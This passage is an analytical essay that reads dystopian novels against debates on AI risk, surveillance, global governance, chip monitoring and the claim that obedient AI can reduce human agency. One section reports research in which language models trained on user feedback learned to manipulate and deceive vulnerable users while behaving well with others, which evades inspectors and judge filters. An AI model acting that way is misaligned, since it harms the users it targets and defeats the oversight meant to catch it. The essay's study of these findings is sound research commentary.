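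Amodei cites *Nineteen Eighty-Four* when he argues that even if competing powers each had strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no such AI to defend themselves with. Caplan's theory suggests a qualification that Amodei does not make. Foreign rivals weakened the Soviet Union because life in them was visibly better, whereas Oceania is safe from comparison because Eurasia and Eastasia are just as miserable. In a world divided between dictatorships and at least one prosperous democracy, the dictatorships would still face the totalitarian dilemma, unless AI made a regime so inventive that its officials no longer had to learn from foreigners. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by entrenching itself in one large country, without conquering the rest of the world.

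Amodei's main proposal is that democracies stay ahead. He regards the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, pointing to its use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, and wants democracies to stop selling it chips, chip-making tools and datacentres. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects those years to be critical. He also wants democracies to arm themselves with AI. His company, Anthropic, provides its systems to American intelligence and defence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in part of what he recommends, though he also lists AI companies, including his own, among the possible tyrants.

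A coalition of democracies that won this race would have the same protection from conquest that Goldstein attributes to Oceania. Whether it stayed democratic would depend on its internal checks, which Amodei concedes AI weakens by letting so few people operate an army or a surveillance system. He would ban governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and he suggests that the United States might need a constitutional amendment to enforce these limits. For autonomous weapons, he wants safeguards against too few "fingers on the button", possibly including oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

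## Dystopias cited against AI safety measures

Amodei wants limits on what governments may do with AI. Some proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would instead give governments new powers to inspect datacentres, stop research or watch the public. Opponents warn that such measures would create a dystopia, and much of the dispute concerns a paper by Nick Bostrom.

### The vulnerable world and the freedom tag

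Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks humanity was lucky that these are hard to produce.

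Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent even crimes that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

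The remedy depends on who could do the damage. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, the world would need a global authority able to enforce a ban, and Bostrom lists AI among the possible sources of such a weapon. If any individual could cause the damage, governments would have to stop people before they acted, because punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

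To show what it might take to stop people from causing mass destruction, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can see them. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and AI check that the officers do not abuse their position. Even so, the tag would be more thorough than Orwell's telescreen, because it would cover everyone, wherever they went.

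Bostrom calculates that if the tag's price fell to a hypothetical $140 or so per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would have come to about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of GDP adjusted for price differences between countries but slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. He adds that the system would plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

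He also explains in a footnote that he chose the "Orwellian-sounding name" on purpose, as a reminder of all the ways someone could use such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. He calls a system built in advance and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before such a system can operate.

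But Bostrom does not think these dangers settle the matter. A surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so waiting for the discovery before starting to build could be fatal. A careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a worse one begun in a panic. He also predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would put about 800,000 innocent people in prison worldwide.

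Bostrom argues only that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and he declines to say whether they do. Some defenders of political liberty have taken him to mean that even a small chance of a black ball requires governments to watch everyone on earth. Other readers have rightly corrected them, but Bostrom makes the misreading easy. His summary for policymakers says that a general capacity to deal with inventions like easy nukes "would need" real-time surveillance of the whole world. He also writes that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused surveillance to protect privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

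His critics have a better argument when they question whether surveillance is the only defence. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems might also stop an engineered pandemic. Bostrom can correctly answer that a black ball is by definition a technology that devastates civilization despite such defences, but that doesn't show that any such technology exists. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the EA Forum, adds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, though if one person could kill billions, a few thousand such people would be far too many.

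### World government as the greater danger

Caplan thinks efforts to prevent doomsday may do more harm than the dangers they address. In the passage of his chapter that he quotes on Econlib, he describes a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the rationale for a world government, which then turns totalitarian. He cites the twentieth century as evidence that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He writes that countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged total war on it often stifled growth and starved. He names none of the three novels in this passage, but the government he fears would resemble Orwell's Oceania without the rival states.

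Caplan estimates that a thousand-year tyranny is about 25 percentage points more likely under a single world government than in a divided world, so unification would have to reduce the risk of comparably bad catastrophes by about as much to be worth it. Someone who thought AI had a one in three chance of destroying humanity, and that only a world government could prevent this, could accept his figures and still choose unification. Caplan disagrees because he thinks most of these risks are tiny. One of his readers replied in 2008 that death from AI seemed orders of magnitude more probable than death in an aeroplane.

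Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, made a religious version of the argument in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. The lectures were about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy whose rise precedes the end of the world. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". He named Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government. He also said that parts of an "Antichrist-like system" already exist, including tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions.

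Thiel takes his models from other fiction. *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay he published with Sam Wolfe in the magazine First Things, begins with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*. The Hoover Institution's *Part II*, the second half of an earlier interview, mentions Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, who both wrote about the Antichrist. In Solovyov's 1900 story, the Antichrist is a humanitarian whom the world comes to love before it submits to him. Among the rulers in the three novels, he most resembles Huxley's Mustapha Mond, who also offers peace and asks people to give up something they may not miss.

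In the interview, the host read Thiel a sentence from Bostrom's paper about the need for "effective global governance", and Thiel replied that this was "the plot hole in Solovyev and Benson". His lectures suggest a way to fill the hole, which is that a ruler who kept people afraid of the end of the world would not have to conquer them. The host's quotation, as given in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, includes a list of nuclear, pandemic and "techno" threats that is not in Bostrom's sentence.

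This is worrying even for people who don't believe in the Antichrist. Frightened people who would never vote for Oceania might still willingly give a world authority powers that no conqueror could have seized. If the danger later passed, no rival state would be left to make the authority give them back. *EA as Antichrist*, an EA Forum essay that sets out Thiel's reasoning as a list of premises, adds an economic argument. Stagnation leads to conflict because people then fight over a limited pool of resources, and AI appears to be the only likely source of growth in the near future, so people should accept more risk from new technology in exchange for growth. This is a serious case against slowing AI if the premise about growth is true and the added risk is not too large.

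Thiel's argument is weaker as a description of the people he names. Bostrom writes that surveillance and global governance together would make it safe in most cases to continue scientific and technological development, even if his hypothesis were true, so he does not want to stop all science. Thiel also treats very different degrees of cooperation as steps towards the same state. Fortune (2026) reports that he presents the future as a choice between a "one-world state" and Armageddon, which leaves little room for a treaty among countries that keep their own governments.

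Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and in July he and Wolfe published a second essay, which Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* identifies as "The Pope and the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company benefits from light oversight of surveillance technology. This conflict of interest does not prove Thiel wrong. Lichtenberg's more damaging objection is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, even unwittingly, nobody can have an ordinary discussion about whether a particular rule is well designed.

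### The case that the danger lies with the companies

Thiel believes that fear of AI strengthens governments, but James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, believes it strengthens the companies that build AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that executives who warn of extinction while racing to build superintelligence present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". In his view, this role brings them investment and excuses them from democratic control, since a company that claims to be saving the world can treat labour law as a distraction. Each company can also justify its speed by pointing to a less careful competitor. He dismisses the safety-focused image of Anthropic, Amodei's company, as "safety theatre".

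O'Sullivan complains that it is "easier to debate hypothetical panopticons than to dismantle actual ones". He points to handheld devices that direct Amazon warehouse workers along set routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, police forces that use facial recognition to identify protesters, and border agencies that analyse the voices of asylum seekers. The science fiction he mentions is by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and William Gibson, but the warehouse closely resembles Zamyatin's Table of Hours.

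His account of who benefits is more convincing than his account of what governments have done. He says that regulators concentrate on speculative future systems, and one of his main examples is Executive Order 14110, which required American developers of very large models to share information with the government. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. It is also odd that a story that supposedly secures "minimal regulation" would lead to mandatory reporting and safety limits. And even if companies profit from talk of extinction, that is weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

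O'Sullivan is open to some safety measures. He suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous areas of AI research. He would therefore have reason to support some of the measures Thiel fears, as long as the companies did not control them.

### Monitoring chips and monitoring people

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded under another name, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used to train an AI system. Because these governments do not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how the chips were used. The limits would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic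 risk.

The table compares this kind of monitoring with Bostrom's freedom tag. Its entries on appeal and on ending chip monitoring are inferences about how such a system would probably work.

| | Monitoring large chip clusters | The freedom tag |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched? | Companies, governments and laboratories that run large clusters | Everyone |
| What is recorded? | Where the chips are and whether they are training a system above the limit | Continuous video and sound of each person's life |
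| Who can appeal? | Operators in their national courts; governments through negotiation | The wearer can explain himself to an officer, but Bostrom describes no court |
| Can it be ended? | Yes, if governments withdraw or agree that the danger has passed | Perhaps only if a defence against the dangerous technology appears |

The two measures differ so much because of the materials involved. Bostrom notes that restricting ingredients is a good defence when they are scarce but useless when they are everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his story. Advanced AI chips are more like plutonium, since few companies can make them and large clusters need enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors can therefore watch the clusters and ignore almost everybody else. Someone who owns a laptop and talks to a chatbot would have no more contact with these inspectors than with nuclear ones.

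This advantage may not last. If researchers learn to train dangerous systems with fewer chips, governments will have to lower the limit and inspect smaller clusters. If dangerous training becomes possible on ordinary computers, AI would resemble the easy bomb, and enforcing the limit would require surveillance much closer to the freedom tag. Chip monitoring is easiest to reconcile with liberty as a temporary measure that gives researchers time to make AI safe.

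The proposed agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This part is already closer to Orwell. Inspectors cannot learn what someone is working out on a whiteboard by counting chips, so enforcement would have to involve scientists themselves, perhaps through interviews, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Far fewer people would come under suspicion than in Oceania, but the authorities would still be policing ideas, and a right of appeal would matter more for accused scientists than for datacentre operators.

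Caplan's warning applies only weakly to the chip limits, because the United States and China would remain separate countries and each could leave the agreement. Thiel's warning would still apply, since Lichtenberg lists worldwide treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums among the mechanisms that Thiel thinks a future tyrant could use. The most likely route to tyranny is for governments to inspect every private cluster but exempt their own military ones. They alone could then use the most capable AI, and the agreement would have left no one able to resist them.

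## Zamyatin and the argument that obedient AI can reduce human agency

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI system could take away people's control over their future even if it simply did what its users wanted, because in serving their intentions it may learn to change those intentions. It could do this without lying, coercing anyone or seeking power for itself. The paper closes with Zamyatin's *We* as an example of a society in which people have become almost perfectly predictable.

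### Why an AI might simplify people

Under intent alignment, a system counts as safe if it does what people intend or would approve of. A capable system could meet that standard by finding out what a person wants, or by leading the person to want something easier to supply. If changing what the person wants takes less effort and nothing penalises it, a system built to search for good solutions may well find that approach.

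Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a small grid whose squares contain rich food, basic food, social contact, a danger and something unknown. A superhuman AI tasked with maximising the mouse's rewards removes the danger, which is helpful, but it goes on removing squares until the mouse has only what it needs to survive and is very easy to look after.

The paper predicts that an AI will start by changing the human goals that are easiest to change. Hunger hardly changes, and curing cancer is a scientific problem. Reducing class inequality is a social problem, and an AI could appear to make progress on it by persuading people to mind inequality less. The paper calls the end point "domestication", in which people keep their basic drives and little else.

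The argument depends on what causes human intentions. According to Mitelut and colleagues, the usual picture of alignment has a person's intentions influencing the AI's behaviour but not the reverse, as if intentions came from outside the physical world. They compare this to dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate. In their own causal diagram, intentions have causes, including biology, upbringing, politics and the AI itself. They concede that their claim about other researchers' assumptions is only their opinion, and they cite plenty of work on deception and on systems that tamper with human feedback.

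A diagram can represent manipulation only if it includes an arrow from the AI to the person. That arrow need not be part of a loop, although the paper presents the choice as one between diagrams with loops and diagrams without them. If a diagram has separate entries for Monday's and Tuesday's intentions, the arrows can run from Monday's intentions to the AI's advice and then to Tuesday's intentions.

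An obvious objection is that people also intend to stay free. Someone who asks an AI to plan a career does not want it to reshape their ambitions to make the planning easier, and an AI that did so would arguably not be aligned with their intent. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that nobody can rely on users' wish to stay free, because users seldom state it and may not notice when it is violated. They argue that AI systems must therefore treat preserving agency as a separate and primary goal, though they say they would accept a version of intent alignment that explicitly gave AI systems this task. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as intent.

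### Why feeling in control proves little

Mitelut and colleagues doubt that people would notice an AI system choosing their goals for them. They rely on research into the "sense of agency", the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. On the theory they think best supported, the brain predicts the effects of a movement and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If the two match, the person feels in control. This comparison is a good way to tell whether you raised your arm or somebody else lifted it, but it doesn't show who gave you the idea of raising it.

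People can also feel that they caused a simple event when they did not. The paper cites experiments in which this happened because researchers had primed people to think of the event beforehand, or because an outside event matched their prediction. In other experiments, people preferred an option they could control to one with better results. An AI system could exploit that preference by steering people towards choices that give quick, reliable responses.

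Meeting people's psychological needs would do little more to protect their agency. Self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation, holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and accepted by others. Mitelut and colleagues point out that a slave might feel all three by making small choices within forced work, being good at it and belonging to a community of other slaves.

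Their argument about prediction is less convincing. Researchers have used brain scans to predict some simple choices better than chance several seconds before a person acts, and the paper suggests that an AI which predicted more than, say, 30 per cent of someone's future choices could be said to "preempt" that person's agency. The figure means little without the number of options, since tossing a coin correctly predicts about half of all choices between two options. Predicting a choice is also different from controlling it, since someone who orders the same breakfast every day is easy to predict but may still be choosing freely. Prediction threatens agency when the predictor can use it to decide what people see or to change what they want.

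### A formula for preserving agency

Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. This definition is narrower than the capacity to choose goals and affect the world, because it excludes goals that would harm the person. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they require that a person have several valuable goals to choose from and be able to achieve them.

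Suppose someone has *k* such goals at time *t*. A function *f* scores each goal *g* for its long-term worth and for the person's ability to reach it, and the person's agency *F* is the sum of the scores:

*F*(*t*) = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*gₖ*)

The paper multiplies each goal's score after an action by a weight, because in a plain sum one huge gain could outweigh the loss of everything else. The weight is 1 if the score has stayed the same or risen, and a penalty, written ζ (zeta), if it has fallen.

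Suppose three goals score 10 each, for a total of 30, and an AI proposes something that would raise the first to 25 but cut the other two to 4 each. The plain sum would rise to 33, so the proposal looks like an improvement. But if ζ is 0.25, each damaged goal counts for only 1, and the total is 27. The AI should then leave things as they are unless the proposal brings another benefit worth more than 3.

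The full version adds up these weighted scores for everyone whom the action affects, and the AI chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*E*(*a*, *I*) + *K*(*F*, *a*)

where *E* is the AI's estimate of how acceptable a person with intention *I* would find the action, and *K* is the weighted agency score. An ordinary intent-aligned system, as the paper defines it, maximises *E* alone. This shows how close the paper comes to equating a person's intention with a person's approval. An AI that tries to do what you mean differs from one that tries to make you say yes, and the argument applies most clearly to the second.

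The paper says its formula allows for the possibility that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency, but as written the formula has trouble doing so. If ζ lies between 0 and 1, destroying a goal that scores 10 lowers the total by at most 10, so a large enough gain will always justify it. If ζ is a large negative number, the penalty multiplies whatever is left of the goal. With ζ at −10, cutting a goal from 10 to 4 contributes −40, while destroying it completely contributes 0, so the AI would score higher by destroying it. Penalising the amount lost would fix this. The mistake shows how easily a rule meant to protect options could favour eliminating them, but it does not affect the main argument, and the paper offers its equations as a conceptual sketch.

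### How a small nudge leaves one option standing

In the first of the paper's simulations, a simulated person picks at random among four actions 10,000 times. One pays 1 every time, another pays 4 a quarter of the time, another pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the last pays 100 once in a hundred tries. Each is therefore worth 1 on average. An AI watches and estimates the value of each action by temporal-difference learning, a standard method that moves an estimate part of the way towards each new result. For single choices with no later consequences, the usual form of the rule is

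new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

where 0.1 is the learning rate that Mitelut and colleagues chose. Although the four actions are equally good, over ten runs the AI ranked them best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time.

A smaller example, not in the paper, shows where the bias comes from. It uses the first three actions, called A, B and C, and starts every estimate at 1.

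| What happens | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | AI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Any |
| The person tries B and gets nothing | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | A or C |
| The person tries C and gets 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | C |
| C pays nothing six times running | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.01 | C |
| C pays nothing a seventh time | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | A |

One lucky result keeps C in first place through six failures. This does no harm by itself, since the options are equally good and the person is free to ignore the advice.

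The second simulation has no AI. The value the person places on each action drifts at random, to represent the influence of the outside world, and after 10,000 steps the person still chooses all four actions. The third adds an AI that recommends the action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value the person places on that action. The AI's influence is only 0.005 times that of the random drift, yet the person ends up choosing a single action nearly all the time.

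Such a weak push can matter because it always goes in the same direction. Suppose each random push falls anywhere between −1 and 1, while the AI always adds 0.005 to the same action. After 10,000 steps, the random pushes will typically have moved a value by about 58, because they mostly cancel out, and the AI will have moved it by 50. After a million steps, the random pushes would typically have moved it by roughly 580, and the AI by 5,000.

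In the three-option example, suppose a person values A, B and C at 1 each and chooses among them in proportion to those values. If each recommendation of C adds 0.005 to its value, then after 200 recommendations C is worth 2 and the person chooses it half the time. After 1,000 it is worth 6 and is chosen 75 per cent of the time, and after 10,000 it is chosen 96 per cent of the time. The AI's early recommendations would switch between options, but each period an option spent as the top recommendation would lastingly raise its value to the person and make it more likely to be the top recommendation again. As the person comes to value C more, successful recommendations of C also bring larger rewards, which raise the AI's estimate of C under the same learning rule.

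Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. They first tested an AI that saw only the person's starting values, because some researchers have suggested that recommendation systems should not update their picture of the user. Options still disappeared, though less severely. They then set a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option, and the person kept a wider range of choices. They rightly call this result trivial, because if nobody could push the value of C above 1.5 in the example, the person would never choose it more than 43 per cent of the time. The simulation did not test whether an AI could calculate the agency score in their formula.

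The simulations support less than the paper claims. Mitelut and colleagues write that optimisation necessarily leads to loss of agency, but the simulated AI never discovers that changing people is useful, because the programmers made it nudge them. The simulations also include nothing that pulls the person's values back, whereas real people get bored, compare notes with friends and sometimes resent being steered.

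The simulated person loses options but collects much more reward with the AI than without it. This result is more troubling than the paper's brief mention of it suggests, because anyone who measured only satisfaction would call the loss of options a success. The simulation cannot settle whether contented people can still have been wronged.

### Models trained to please their users

Williams and Carroll (2024) provide better evidence that an AI could learn to manipulate people without anyone programming it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train large language models in settings that resembled practical use. The reward was feedback from simulated users, like the thumbs-up that real users give. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the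 feedback, including manipulation and deception.

The models learned this even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics. They identified and targeted those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to find. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and would otherwise probably see only a few. On a service with 100 million users, 2 per cent is two million people.

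Williams and Carroll discuss two remedies that may seem promising: continuing safety training alongside the training on feedback, and using other language models as judges to filter out problematic answers. However, a judge can filter out only the manipulation it detects, so subtler kinds could in principle remain.

The experiment strengthens the case against making approval the target. It does not show that the models simplified anyone's wants or changed them for long, and because its users were simulated, it cannot show how often anything like this happens in real conversations. The experiment also suggests a different outcome from the one Mitelut and colleagues describe. Their simulated person is left with one option, and their account of simplified people suggests a society that grows more uniform. A model that treats 2 per cent of its users differently could reduce those users' agency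 while society otherwise looked much as before.

### The novel behind the epigraph

Mitelut and colleagues begin their conclusion with a passage that calls the people of the One State "utterly predictable and completely happy". The words come from a translator's introduction to a 1993 edition of *We*, not from Zamyatin. The authors then describe the novel themselves as one in which both machines and humans "have reached nearly optimal behavior". (They also date its publication to 1921, three years too early.)

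The regime does not call its people perfect until late in the book. In Record Thirty-One of the Standard Ebooks text, the State Journal announces an operation on the imagination and tells its readers that they are perfect "from now on", admitting that their own machines had been more perfect than they were. It says that pumps never smile dreamily and cranes never sigh at night, while the Guardians have seen and heard citizens doing both more and more often. It adds that the official historians have resigned to avoid recording this behavior.

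The novel is mostly about a state that tries and fails to make people predictable. The state has to use force even to carry out the operation. A schoolteacher tells D-503 that the children went to it in a herd and had to be tied up afterwards. In *Record Forty*, the authorities round up everyone without a certificate showing they have had the operation, including D-503, and tie them to tables.

This weakens *We* as an illustration of the paper's argument. The kind of AI Mitelut and colleagues have in mind would never need to tie anyone down, because people would come to want what it offered. Huxley's sleep-teaching is closer to this kind of influence, but his state chooses its slogans deliberately, while the AI would change people as a by-product of serving them. *We* better supports the opposite point, that people may resist simplification even after a thousand years of it.

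The novel does contain the paper's central idea, in a scene the paper does not cite. After reading the announcement, D-503 goes to I-330 in high spirits, and she mockingly extends his reasoning. Desires are painful, she says, so happiness must be the state in which no desires remain, and mathematicians should mark it with a minus sign. He stammers that this is absolute zero, minus 273 degrees. She agrees, and calls it a rather cool temperature. A machine that scored itself by the number of unsatisfied desires would also reach a perfect score if people had no desires left, without having satisfied any.

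### The last number and the optimal society

I-330 has already told D-503 why she thinks no society can be final. In *Record Thirty*, she reveals that her group will seize the *Integral* on its first flight. He objects that this would be a revolution, which he thinks is impossible because the revolution that founded the One State was the last. She asks him, as a mathematician, to name the last number. He says there is none, since numbers are infinite, and she replies that revolutions are infinite too. She thinks the founders were right to revolt but went wrong when they began to believe nobody would ever have reason to revolt against them. She expects her own side to make the same mistake when it grows old.

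I-330 takes her reasoning from physics. Entropy, loosely speaking, measures how far differences such as those in temperature have evened out, and once they are gone nothing more can happen. She calls the One State's evenly distributed happiness "psychological entropy". Zamyatin later made the same argument in his own name in *On Literature, Revolution and Entropy* (Zamyatin, 1961), an essay that first appeared in Moscow in 1924. He opens by quoting the exchange about the last number, then argues that dogma is entropy in thought, a crust that forms as a living idea cools, and that heretics are the only remedy.

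An optimal society would be the kind of last number that I-330 says cannot exist. To optimise anything, an AI needs a measure that ranks the possible results, and once it has found the best one, any later disagreement with the measure looks like an error to correct. Mitelut and colleagues partly agree with I-330. They want to keep options open, and they regret that people in the world of *We* can no longer grow beyond its perfections. But their formula compares each goal a person has now with the same goal a moment later, so it gives no weight to goals that nobody has thought of yet, which are the goals that heretics supply.

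Heretics also do badly when judged by their immediate effects. Zamyatin admits that they are "harmful to everybody today". He writes, perhaps ironically, that it was right to behead the French revolutionary Babeuf in 1797, because Babeuf had arrived 150 years early. I-330 is prepared to turn the *Integral*'s engines on the ground below, which would kill many people and so end their agency. An AI that weighed everyone's agency over the next ten years would almost certainly stop her. If it looked 150 years ahead, it might decide differently, but its forecast would be close to guesswork.

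The essay is a literary manifesto and doesn't establish its "law of revolution". Zamyatin says that somebody will find the exact formula some day. Violent upheavals, including the one he lived through, have often left people with fewer choices. A more modest claim still challenges the idea of an optimal society: any measure people adopt now may be mistaken, so they should be able to replace it.

### Who would judge human agency

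Mitelut and colleagues discuss the difficulty of forecasting as an objection to their own proposal. An AI would have to decide how many people to consider, how many of their capacities to track and how far ahead to look. The number of possible sequences of choices grows very fast. One person who faces a single three-way choice each day has about 200 trillion in a month, and two such people together have about 4 × 10²⁸.

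They agree that a perfect calculation may be impossible, but argue that AI systems must perform some version of it if humanity is to be safe. As a practical substitute, they suggest that systems check each proposed action against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would rule out almost everything the One State does, but it might not catch the harm in their own simulation, where nobody is arrested, enslaved or silenced. The declaration's protection of freedom of opinion comes closest to covering this harm, but it is hard to say when a long series of truthful recommendations begins to violate it.

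The paper offers no solution to the objection that these checks would slow AI down and limit the problems it could solve. It adds that people already consider one another's interests all the time and still get things done. It also acknowledges that its proposal would not solve the technical problem of making an AI pursue the right goal, including the goal of preserving agency.

A harder objection is that AI systems, not humans, would do the judging. Mitelut and colleagues write that AI systems must increasingly evaluate effects on agency, because people will be unable to follow what a much more intelligent system is doing. In a footnote, they call it "quite feasible" that AI systems that chose goals for people would be safer than systems that pursued the goals people chose for themselves. Since they count only goals that promote well-being towards agency, the AI would also have to decide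 which of a person's goals deserve protection. This is very close to the role of the Benefactor, who also claims to know better than people what is good for them, and who would not count I-330's goals among those worth protecting.

The paper does not consider the resemblance, but part of its reply to another objection is relevant. The objection might be that giving up control for safety is a natural step, as it was for cells that became parts of larger organisms. The paper responds by asking who would have the authority to make that bargain for everyone, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all agency to a technology with no known limit. Both questions apply equally to an AI that judges agency on people's behalf.

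Some of the paper's other suggestions give the AI less to judge. It describes an experimental approach in which one artificial agent helps another, whose goals it does not know, by increasing the number of situations the other can reach. This count treats trivial and important options alike, so Mitelut and colleagues want to restrict it to options that promote well-being, which again requires a judgment about what those are. The hard limit in their last simulation avoids that judgment. It requires measuring how far an AI is shifting people's preferences, which is difficult, but it doesn't require deciding which preferences are good. People could set the limit themselves and change it later.

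## Huxley, contentment and human dignity

In a simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a simulated person paired with an AI ended up with fewer options but more reward. Huxley had already asked whether such an exchange can wrong people who are happy with it. Mustapha Mond and the Savage argue about this in the last chapters of *Brave New World*. Mond is a better advocate than Orwell's O'Brien because he knows exactly what he has taken from the people he rules. He has read Shakespeare, keeps a Bible in his safe, and still thinks his subjects are better off without either.

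### Mond's argument

Mond makes his case in no particular order. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. A society can be stable only if the state conditions its members.
2. Conditioning makes them content, since they get what they want and never want what they can't get.
3. Their contentment is worth more than the art, truth and freedom they lose.

He concludes that the World State is right to condition people.

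In *Brave New World*, Mond argues from history that conditioning is necessary. After the anthrax bombs of the Nine Years' War, people were willing to have even their appetites controlled, since truth and beauty mean little to someone under bombardment. The World State had to give up art because tragedies come out of unstable lives, and nobody there could write *Othello* or understand it. It also gave up much of science, since any discovery might upset the social order, and Mond himself censors research.

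The Savage hates the sacrifices Mond has made, but he hardly disputes that the citizens are content. The decisive exchange concerns Violent Passion Surrogate, a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin and produces the physical effects of fear and rage without any danger. The Savage says he likes the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, "real danger", freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and the Savage agrees. He therefore rejects the third premise, that contentment is worth more than what is given up for it, and he could do so even if he accepted everything Mond says about stability and conditioning.

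People can value the right to be unhappy without wanting to be unhappy, just as people who value the right to divorce usually hope not to need it. Mond blurs this difference by listing what the right would include, from old age and hunger to syphilis, cancer, typhoid and torture. After a long silence the Savage claims them all. His answer is stirring, but it is a poor argument because a free country can vaccinate against typhoid. He should have asked why people must accept disease in order to have poetry.

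In a later foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was giving the Savage only two alternatives, "an insane life in Utopia" and a primitive, hardly less abnormal life in an Indian village. He also admitted that the Savage often speaks more rationally than his upbringing would warrant. The premise most open to attack is therefore that stability requires conditioning, which the Savage does not challenge.

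Superintelligence would further weaken Mond's argument for castes, which is that somebody has to do the dull work without resenting it, because machines could do that work instead. A 2020 review essay in The New Atlantis cites a character in a Michel Houellebecq novel who thinks Huxley's only mistake was to expect society to accept genetic castes. The character considers it hypocritical to call the rest of Huxley's world a nightmare, and the essay likewise describes Huxley as foreseeing "not our fears but some of our deepest aspirations".

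Mond says the World State holds back labour-saving inventions because it once put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour working day, and the only results were unrest and a large rise in soma consumption. But Huxley invented this experiment, and even in the novel the state had bred and trained its subjects for work. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how other people would use their leisure.

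### The experience machine

Violent Passion Surrogate resembles, on a small scale, the experience machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought they want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he is right, more matters in a life than how it feels from the inside, contrary to the theory that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls "mental statism".

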